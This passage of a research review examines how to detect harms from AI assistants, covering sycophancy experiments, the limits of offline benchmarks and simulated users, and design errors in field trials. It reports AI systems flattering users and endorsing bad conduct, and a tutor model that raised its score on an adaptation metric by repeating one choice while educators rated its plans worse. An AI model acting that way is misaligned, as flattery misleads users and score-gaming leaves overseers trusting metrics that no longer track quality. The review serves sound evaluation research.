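*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that sycophancy generally distorts decisions. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic, and recorded their final choices.

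The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, users leaning toward a large gift and users leaning toward a small one made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than the same groups did without a chatbot. If the chatbot had strengthened users' leanings, the two groups would have moved apart, which is what 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted.

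A likely reason is that even a biased adviser can mention something the user had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people with the ordinary chatbot were more accurate than people without one. The more sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less similar than the ordinary one did, but still no more different than they were without a chatbot.

This experiment improves on the one on real conflicts by including a group without AI and measuring actual choices instead of reported intentions. It does not refute the earlier findings, because deciding how to invest differs from deciding whether one owes a friend an apology, where admitting a mistake hurts. The results are also compatible, since advice from a sycophantic assistant can be better than no advice and still be worse than advice from a franker one. Being worse than the franker advice is enough to make it misaligned helpfulness.

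In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that moderately friendly versions appealed to people more than extremely friendly ones. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that people are fairly content with how sycophantic current products are. They don't seem to reward a company for adding much more sycophancy, but they do seem to penalize it for replacing validation with criticism. That would explain why Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference for sycophancy, since they compared roughly the commercial level with an assistant that criticized people. User ratings may therefore discourage companies from making their assistants more sycophantic without giving them a reason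 to make them less so.

A common objection to all these experiments is that researchers created the sycophantic versions themselves, usually with a written instruction, and that no company would sell an assistant told to agree with everything. This is a good reason to discount results from the most extreme versions. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with 102 other models and found that the ordinary one was about average in sycophancy, while the more sycophantic one was far beyond what companies offer. The objection is weaker against the live experiment on real conflicts, where the researchers matched the rate of sycophancy in commercial models. The models have also changed. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according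 to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

Some users also have good reasons to want affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who sought out ChatGPT's support, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Such accounts can show why people value the support, but not whether it leaves them better off. The four-week trial of friendlier chatbots found no average benefit in a cross-section of British adults, but that average could hide a real benefit to the few who had nobody else to talk to.

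## Whether offline evaluation could detect these harms

OpenAI could have tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy before any user saw it, but none of the tests that decided the release measured it. Some of the harms found in trials might therefore have been detectable offline. An offline test also costs far less than a trial, and a developer can finish it before anyone is harmed. The argument for running field trials anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

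1. The harm is a change in a person over time.
2. Offline evaluation scores a model's outputs.
3. Scores for outputs do not predict the change in the person.
4. Users do not notice the change themselves, so asking them will not reveal it.
5. Therefore, researchers have to randomize people and follow them.

Premise 1 fits learning loss, deskilling and never-skilling. It fits overreliance less well, because one bad decision can do harm without changing the person who makes it. An experiment lasting a few minutes can detect overreliance, but it still needs a person to make the decision.

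Premise 2 is true of benchmarks. Simulated users are an attempt to get around this limitation by letting a developer score what an imitation person does after reading the model's answer.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Doctors measure blood pressure to predict strokes. Similarly, a score for a model's outputs would be good enough if it reliably predicted harm to users.

### Medical advice with and without real users

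The best evidence for premise 3 comes from an online experiment on medical advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, decided what to do (from staying at home to calling an ambulance), and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

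The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had another AI model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an AI model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions.

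Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. About 34 percent of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39 percent of those in people's final answers. The scoring may also explain some of the gap, because an answer counted as right if it included one correct condition. People listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right.

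A developer could find the first problem offline by giving models incomplete descriptions. The second depends on the user's judgment, and neither of the offline methods that Bean and colleagues tried predicted how users would do. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. On the 236 questions the researchers picked about the same conditions, a model's score was largely unrelated to how well people did using it. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20 percent.

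Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing what to do, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

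This is strong evidence that these offline tests don't predict whether the help works for this task, but it doesn't show whether they could detect help that leaves people less able afterward. The participants also only imagined having the symptoms, so they had less reason than sick people to describe them carefully. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users.

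### The same model in a logged-in account

Offline tests can also score answers that differ from the ones users receive. Most benchmarks put each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini can use stored information about the user. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also put these prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without an account.

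When the prompt asked for company recommendations, 93 percent of the answers generated without an account included Tesla, compared with 35 percent of those generated in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts produced all four possible answers.

The researchers had picked benchmark questions whose answers already varied offline, so these results exaggerate how often a user's account changes a factual answer. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because chat products also add their own standing instructions. The study measured how much answers varied, not whether they harmed anyone. It does identify a gap in offline tests of sycophancy, because a test without memory will miss any flattery that increases as an assistant learns about a user.

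Developers could close some of this gap offline. When the researchers added an invented user profile to each prompt, recommendations became at least as varied as those in real accounts. This does not show that a given person would get the same answers as a profile invented to imitate her.

### How well simulated users imitate people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulators were more cooperative than people and seldom vague or frustrated, so the agents succeeded more often with them. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

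Simulated users sometimes overstate an agent's performance and sometimes understate it, so a developer cannot correct the results just by adjusting them downward. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which studied users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) reports similarly mixed errors in a classroom pilot of an AI tutor, though with only eight participants.

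A simulator can help detect overreliance only if it relies on the assistant about as often as people do. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared simulators with the people in Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment in which participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. For questions about college mathematics, people relied on confidently worded answers 90 percent of the time and on hesitant ones 15 percent of the time. One simulator relied on confident answers 5 percent of the time and never on hesitant ones, while another relied on confident answers 95 percent of the time and on hesitant ones 83 percent of the time.

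With a different method, the best simulator's estimates of how often people relied on answers were still off by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have given an average error of 4.6. The simulators were open models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and the researchers could compare them only with published averages. Stronger models might be more accurate, but a developer would have to check whether they are.

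The most favorable result comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine models for mathematics tutoring or writing, then simulated the same users. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of each person raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the tutoring from 0.61 to 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The method cost less than 3 percent as much as using people.

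But the researchers derived the profiles from the same conversations they were simulating, which a developer could not do for a product nobody had used. The simulators also predicted ratings. OpenAI's users seemed to like the April update, so a simulator that predicted their ratings perfectly would probably have given it high ratings too.

Simulated students could reveal learning loss only if they learned, or failed to learn, as real students do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) observes that hardly any research has thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a more promising method that trains a simulator on many students' records and then on one student's, so that it imitates how that student revises answers after guidance. But records of tutored students do not show how much they would have learned without the tutor.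 A simulator could learn that only from data that include a comparison group, so somebody has to run the trial first.

A simulation can reproduce its designers' assumptions. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulated 20 students who could take their worries to a friend or a chatbot. In all ten versions of the classroom, a chatbot that affirmed everything left students less self-reliant than no chatbot did, which is consistent with fears about sycophancy. But under the simulation's rules, confiding in a friend or keeping a worry to oneself always raised self-reliance, so students without a chatbot could never become less self-reliant. Tamai and Dan point this out and say that their quantities "do not measure effects on human users."

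### Harms that are visible in transcripts

The strongest reply to premise 3 is that a developer may not need to imitate the user. When an assistant hands over answers or endorses bad conduct, the behavior is visible in its responses, so the developer can count how often it happens.

In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to students in an American university course on AI. They had the same model sort the replies into five levels of help. It classified 55 percent as complete solutions, 40 percent as explanations and 0.3 percent as hints. Its labels matched human ones about 75 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes confused explanations with solutions. A school could run such a test in a day, and it would very likely have flagged the plain GPT-4 chat in the Turkish trial. Cheng and colleagues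 also found offline that commercial models endorsed bad conduct more than people did, before they measured how this affected people.

So missing a harm offline does not prove that offline tests cannot catch it. In OpenAI's case, nobody had run the relevant test before approving the release. In tutoring, researchers run many tests but rarely compare the results with how much students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on AI tutors. In 86 percent of them, the evidence covered at least the quality of the teaching. Only 11 percent measured how much people learned, and only one paper tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the papers never set out to measure learning, so these are not failure rates.

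*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) is typical of the larger group. It compares replies to the same student mistakes and rates the better models close to expert human tutors, but it does not measure whether any student learned from the replies. Premise 3 is therefore unproven for most such tests.

Some offline tests also fail because their prompts differ from what users actually ask, which developers can fix without a trial. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a benchmark misleads an organization whose tasks differ from the benchmark's. For example, an assistant might answer 95 percent of routine questions correctly and 60 percent of unusual ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would score it at 77.5 percent, but a firm where 80 percent of questions are unusual would get correct answers only 67 percent of the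 time. A test for answer-giving has the same problem if its prompts are polite requests for an explanation and real students type "answer?".

Harm depends on the user as well as the assistant, so even a well-designed count of bad behavior does not measure it. GPT-4o was the assistant in both experiments, but the programmers learned less about a new library, while the Middlebury students probably did not learn less on average. An offline test would have given GPT-4o the same score before both experiments, because it cannot account for how people will use the assistant.

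Offline sycophancy scores are also only loosely connected to outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic by their measure, yet it did not push people further toward the choice they already favored. Naveed and Fain's assistants differed greatly in accuracy on a multi-turn test with a simulated user. The emails that people improved with them did not differ detectably in quality, but the groups were small.

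Lee and colleagues checked their measure against three exams that students took without AI. After they accounted for earlier grades and the kinds of requests students made, the average level of help explained only an additional 1 to 2 percent of the variation in exam scores, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that handing over answers is harmless, because nearly every student got a high level of help. Testing this would require a comparison with students whose assistant withheld answers.

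### Validating a surrogate measure

An offline score is a surrogate for the outcome that matters. To validate it, researchers score several assistants offline, measure that outcome for each in a trial, and check whether the two rankings agree.

Suppose a company scores five AI tutors offline from 0 to 100, giving higher scores to tutors that hand over fewer complete answers. It then uses an exam that students take alone to compare practice with each tutor to practice without AI.

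| Tutor | Offline score | Offline rank | Effect on exam (points) | Trial rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 75 | 2 | +3 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 20 | 5 | −6 | 5 |

The differences between the ranks are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of agreement, is

1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

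A cutoff score of 50 on the offline test would separate the two tutors that lowered exam results from the three that didn't, so the company could use the test to screen out bad tutors. It should not use the test to pick the best one, because Tutor A ranked first on the test but third in the trial.

Five tutors are also too few to establish much, since two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 12 percent of the time. The trial results are uncertain too, and with a margin of error of four points on each effect, only the harm from Tutor E would be clear.

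*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a validation. In summer 2026, it randomly assigned students to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Students answered questions like those on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, without help before and after the session. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, roughly as much as human tutoring.

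Separately, expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI models, and the researchers checked transcripts for six good teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The models' scores differed clearly, but some models that scored poorly still produced gains equivalent to human tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies made up for weaker teaching. On the mathematics questions, students of faster tutors sent more messages, and those who sent more messages did more correct practice and learned more. Neither the experts' ratings nor the transcript checks measured speed.

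This is a reason not to choose a tutor by its teaching scores alone, but the scores could still be useful. Each AI tutor had only about 160 students, and learning gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two tutors would have to differ by roughly 3.6 points, more than half the benefit of AI tutoring, for the trial to distinguish the difference from chance. The scores might predict smaller differences that the trial could not detect.

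The trial was also not designed to find harm. Every AI tutor had instructions to teach, and no comparison group spent the hour practicing alone. An assistant could have taught students less than they would have learned by practicing alone and still have beaten the videos.

A surrogate can also stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built a measure of how well an AI tutor adapts to a learner. It scored each of the five activities the tutor planned against a description of the learner, then averaged the scores. They trained an open model to improve on the weakest plans. Its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

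The model got the highest average by repeating the best-scoring choice in all five activities. If a beginner needs close guidance, the measure still gives full credit for it in the fifth activity, when a good teacher would have started to withdraw it. The educators noticed the repetition. Their ratings are a surrogate too, since no students used the plans, but the result is a warning for companies that train on their own sycophancy or tutoring tests. They need to keep at least one test out of training and run a new trial when the score has risen far beyond the range in which they validated it.

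### What users notice and what logs record

Premise 4 is too strong. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, and experienced developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But the programmers learning a new library did notice gaps in their understanding, and ChatGPT users helped expose the flattery in the April update. The argument still works with the weaker premise that a company can't count on users to notice. A learning loss is especially hard to notice, because a student would have to know how much she would have learned without the assistant.

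Usage logs are a third option, because they record what people did without asking them to judge it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values.

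Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Logs are much better than trials at finding something this rare. If a thousand people in a trial each had 12 conversations, only about nine of the 12,000 conversations would have such potential at that rate. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software development.

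Reading logs can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. For example, some users sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back saying things like "it wasn't me" and that they regretted sending them.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This also held when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. When users had followed the assistant's advice against their own values, ratings were below average, often because they had already expressed regret. Users therefore seem to recognize some harms but not others, which supports the weaker version of premise 4.

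The logs have no comparison group. Someone who ends a relationship after Claude calls her partner toxic might have ended it anyway, or might have heard the same thing from a friend. People in distress may be more likely both to seek validation from an assistant and to act on a false belief, so the two could be correlated in the logs even if the assistant did not cause the action.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations. They consider this a likely lower bound, since many people never return to report what happened. The figure probably does understate how many users acted on false beliefs or regretted what they did, but it may overstate the harm that Claude caused, because some of those users would have believed and done the same things without it.

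Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In the rated conversations, potential for harm increased during 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any particular model, because the people giving ratings may have changed, or become more willing to confide in Claude.

The study would also miss most of the harms found in the education trials. It examined conversations one at a time, so it could not track a person's skills over time. Its definition excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or live by her values, so a student who had Claude do all her homework would not normally count.

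A company can compare two versions of an assistant by rating conversations from an A/B test, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in GPT-5, but it would still have to contact users later to find out whether one version leaves them worse off.

### When a trial is necessary

Researchers must randomize people and follow them to detect a harm that nobody has yet connected to a visible behavior. Once trials have established that connection, a new version of an assistant may not need its own field trial. For example, if trials have shown that students learn less with a tutor that hands over answers, a developer who finds its new tutor handing over answers to similar students already has good reason to change it.

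A good offline score is less informative than a bad one, because offline evaluations cover only the behaviors somebody thought to test. A new trial is therefore most justified when the product or its users have changed in ways the earlier trials did not cover. For example, a score validated on a chat assistant may not predict what programmers learn when they use a coding agent.

An online trial is sometimes enough. Bean and colleagues could detect the failure of medical advice in an online experiment because the failure happened within one conversation. A field trial is necessary when the harm depends on what people choose to do over weeks or months, as it did for the chess players who asked for more and more help as their training went on.

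## Sources of error in field trials of AI assistants

More can go wrong in a trial that lasts weeks or months than in a short experiment. People in the comparison group can find an assistant elsewhere, the company can replace the model, and participants who dislike their assignment can leave. Some of these problems make the comparison unfair, while others leave it fair but make the result out of date or the trial too small or too short to detect the harm.

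Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about sources of error in July and August 2025. The studies they discussed tested whether AI helps people do something, most often laboratory biology, rather than whether it harms them. Many of the same errors affect both kinds of trial, because anything that shrinks the measured difference between the groups can make an assistant look less useful or less harmful than it is.

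### Whether the comparison is fair

A drug company can keep a new drug away from the comparison group. As one interviewee pointed out, it is much harder to keep people in an AI trial from opening a chatbot. In the Argentine email experiment, Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 percent of the control group used AI anyway. They found direct evidence for 6 percent and inferred the other 7 percent from sudden jumps in the length of people's replies. Since 84 percent of the other group used the assistant, AI use differed between the groups by 71 percentage points instead of 100. If using AI cost each person 6 points on a later test, the groups' averages would differ by only

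6 × 0.71 ≈ 4.3 points

The interviewees suggested lending the control group laptops that block AI sites, monitoring for AI use, and letting people admit at the end, without penalty, that they used AI. They also suggested removing people who broke the rules, but removing people unevenly can make the groups differ, as happened in the first fraction experiment. It is safer to keep everyone in their original group and use the admissions to estimate how much AI use differed between the groups.

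Researchers can randomize who stops using AI when nearly everyone already uses it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one day (p = 0.03) and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02). Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help.

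This is suggestive evidence of a harm that few people would have thought to test for. But participants knew they were giving up an assistant, which may have prompted them to make plans with friends. The design is also better suited to measuring changes in loneliness than in skill, because two weeks without an assistant may be too short to rebuild a skill lost over two years.

The groups can also affect each other. If a student with an AI tutor passes its answers to a friend in the control group, both may learn less, and comparing the groups would then understate the harm. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a plan for a school trial, would restrict AI access by class list, log requests for help, and test how much plausible amounts of sharing could change the result. The logs would not record answers that students share in person. Assigning whole classes or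 schools to the same condition limits sharing between the groups, but it requires many more students.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's second experiment with software developers shows how refusals can spoil a randomized trial. METR (2026) began it in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the slowdown measured earlier that year. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 open-source projects. As before, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, and developers recorded how long the task took. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

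| Late-2025 experiment | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

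Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut her total time from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66 percent. If she withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5 percent, no matter how the other eight are randomized.

The real bias was probably much smaller, because developers had to guess which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first experiment their guesses were badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that their guesses were partly right. The estimated time saving was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, 5 percent on the others, and 6 percent overall. TFD then assumed that half of all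 developers and tasks were missing and that AI would have helped with them about as much as in the most favorable cases observed. This raised the overall saving to about 20 percent. Because nobody observed the missing tasks, this figure only roughly illustrates how much the missing data could matter.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more basic problem than withholding tasks beforehand, because it makes the two sets of completed tasks differ after randomization. If developers abandon hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without AI will be easier, and AI will look less useful than it is.

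METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people who expected to lose a lot of time without AI less reason to agree to work without it. This probably made the selection bias worse. The cut also makes the two experiments harder to compare, because some of the apparent improvement among returning developers could be due to which of the original 16 came back.

Agents made it hard to measure how long developers spent on a task. If an agent works for an hour while the developer spends ten minutes directing it and fifty minutes on another job, recording the full hour would count six times her actual time on the task and make AI look slower. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times were not always for equivalent work.

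METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks set by the researchers, and randomizing developers instead of tasks. Randomizing developers would prevent them from withholding particular tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias in who takes part and make effects harder to detect.

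In a trial of deskilling, the people who have lost the most skill may be among those least willing to work without AI. If they refuse to take part, the trial will underestimate the average loss. Paying them enough to take part could be expensive. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied so much.

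Researchers can measure people's skill by asking everyone to do an hour of unassisted work every few months. Fewer people are likely to refuse this than a ban on AI for half of their work.

Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids much of the problem, since nobody has to give up AI. Participants also don't need to know which version they have, so their expectations are less likely to affect the result. The sycophancy and chess trials used this design, but it can't detect a harm that both versions cause equally.

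### Whether the result still applies

A company can change a model during a trial without telling anyone. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone planning a three-month cybersecurity study who noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests and that its earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison stays fair, but the result reflects more than one version of the model. An update that reaches some participants earlier than others can bias the comparison.

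In a staggered rollout, people who start early may learn their habits from an old version of the assistant, while those who start later learn from a new one. Researchers could then mistake a difference between versions for an effect of longer use.

The best remedy for changes to the assistant during a trial is a written agreement that the provider will keep one version, including its standing instructions and safety filters, available throughout. If the provider must fix something dangerous, the researchers should record the date and analyze the periods before and after it separately.

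Fixing the assistant's version keeps the treatment constant, but that version may be obsolete by the time the results appear. An essay published by METR describes an eight-week laboratory trial in summer 2025, in which 153 novices attempted basic biology procedures with either AI or only the internet. Companies launched four leading models during those eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

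The essay proposes large trials, perhaps twice a year, to check the offline tests that companies run before each release. This approach works fairly well for learning loss and deskilling, because a company can change a tutor or coding assistant after release, and a few months of use may do limited damage. It works less well for models with published weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

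According to the essay, most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model is straightforward once participants are in place. Comparing models would show whether a harm is specific to one of them. But each model needs enough participants of its own, so the saving is smaller if the trial has to detect a modest effect.

Users change over time, as models do. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice may gain little from AI but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Harm could fall if people learn to catch an assistant's mistakes, or rise if they ask for more and more help, as the chess players did. Researchers can measure experience with AI before the trial, randomize separately among experienced and inexperienced users, and report the effect for each group. This shows whether the effect differs with experience, although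 experienced users may also differ from novices in other ways.

### Whether the trial has enough people

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, the 80 percent chance of detection. For a harm of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in the Turkish trial, the required sample is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. A trial with 110 people in total, the median among the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, would have about an 18 percent chance of detecting a harm of that size.

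Assigning whole classes increases the number because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. If it is 0.1 and each class has 25 students, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

Each group then needs about 1,330 students, or 53 classes.

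When few people use the assistant, a trial needs even more participants. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients, but only 17.1 percent of them used it. The estimated effects on users were about five times the average effects of the offer. If a harm of 0.2 standard deviations fell only on those users, the average effect of the offer would be 0.034 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 13,400 people per group.

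| What the trial has to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Harm of 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| Harm of 0.2 | 392 |
| Harm of 0.2, with whole classes assigned | 1,330 |
| Harm of 0.2 to users, if 17.1% use the assistant | 13,400 |
| Rise in a rare harm from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The last row covers yes-or-no events such as a mental health crisis. If the event normally affects 1 person in 10,000 and the assistant doubles the risk, researchers would expect about 24 cases among 235,000 people without the assistant and 47 among the same number with it. The four-week ChatGPT trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* had 981 participants. At the normal rate, researchers would expect about a tenth of one case among them, so finding none would be almost no evidence of whether the assistant doubles the risk.

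For common harms, testing participants before the trial is an inexpensive way to reduce the sample size needed. If these earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them explains about half the variation in final scores and cuts the required sample size from 392 to about 200. For rare harms, only a large company is likely to have enough users. It could randomly assign them to different versions of the assistant and count serious cases, provided that the cases appear in its records.

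An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. If one user in ten loses 0.9 standard deviations and the other nine each gain 0.1, the average effect is zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to name the important subgroups in advance. It estimates that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect, which would raise the required sample from 392 to nearly 1,600.

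The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI, which would raise the required sample from 392 to about 666 people per group. This would prevent some false alarms, but in a trial of fixed size, researchers would also miss more real harms. For a serious harm, it makes more sense to report the whole confidence interval and say which losses it rules out. For example, ruling out any loss larger than 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group, even if the assistant does no harm.

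### Whether the trial lasts long enough

Companies have run many short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) explains that companies stop so soon because outcomes such as customer retention may take 30 to 90 days to measure, but managers have to decide earlier.

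A short test can miss effects that take longer to appear, as happened in a Facebook experiment. The company removed some quality rules from its ranking system for a random group of users. The rules with the largest effects were those against clickbait and low-quality pages full of advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures than users who still had the rules, but after two years they were less active.

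The workshop's participants thought that such reversals were rare. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95 percent of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. This is good evidence that early usage often predicts later usage, but it is less reassuring about harm to users, because a student can keep using a tutor while her exam results fall. The estimated losses among Chinese students grew over two years. Reversals were also more common for changes to content quality, which resemble sycophancy more closely than most product changes do.

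Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. In a long-term holdout, a company keeps a random group of users on the old version for a year or more. But companies usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes and end experiments early when the results look bad, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about beneficial ones. The product also changes during the holdout, so the result combines the effects of many updates. With AI assistants, users in the holdout can also switch to a competitor.

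A randomized staggered rollout is often easier for an employer or school to accept, since everyone eventually gets the assistant. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, measuring their skill beforehand, and repeatedly testing them without the tool. The organization can hide known errors in otherwise sound work and count how many of the errors people find. It must also count false alarms, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

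If someone finds 50 of 100 hidden errors in one unassisted test and 40 in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance, so researchers have to average over many people or give longer tests. Frequent testing could also prevent the loss of skill it is meant to measure, because each unassisted test is practice. Testing a different random subset of each group on each date would reduce this effect.

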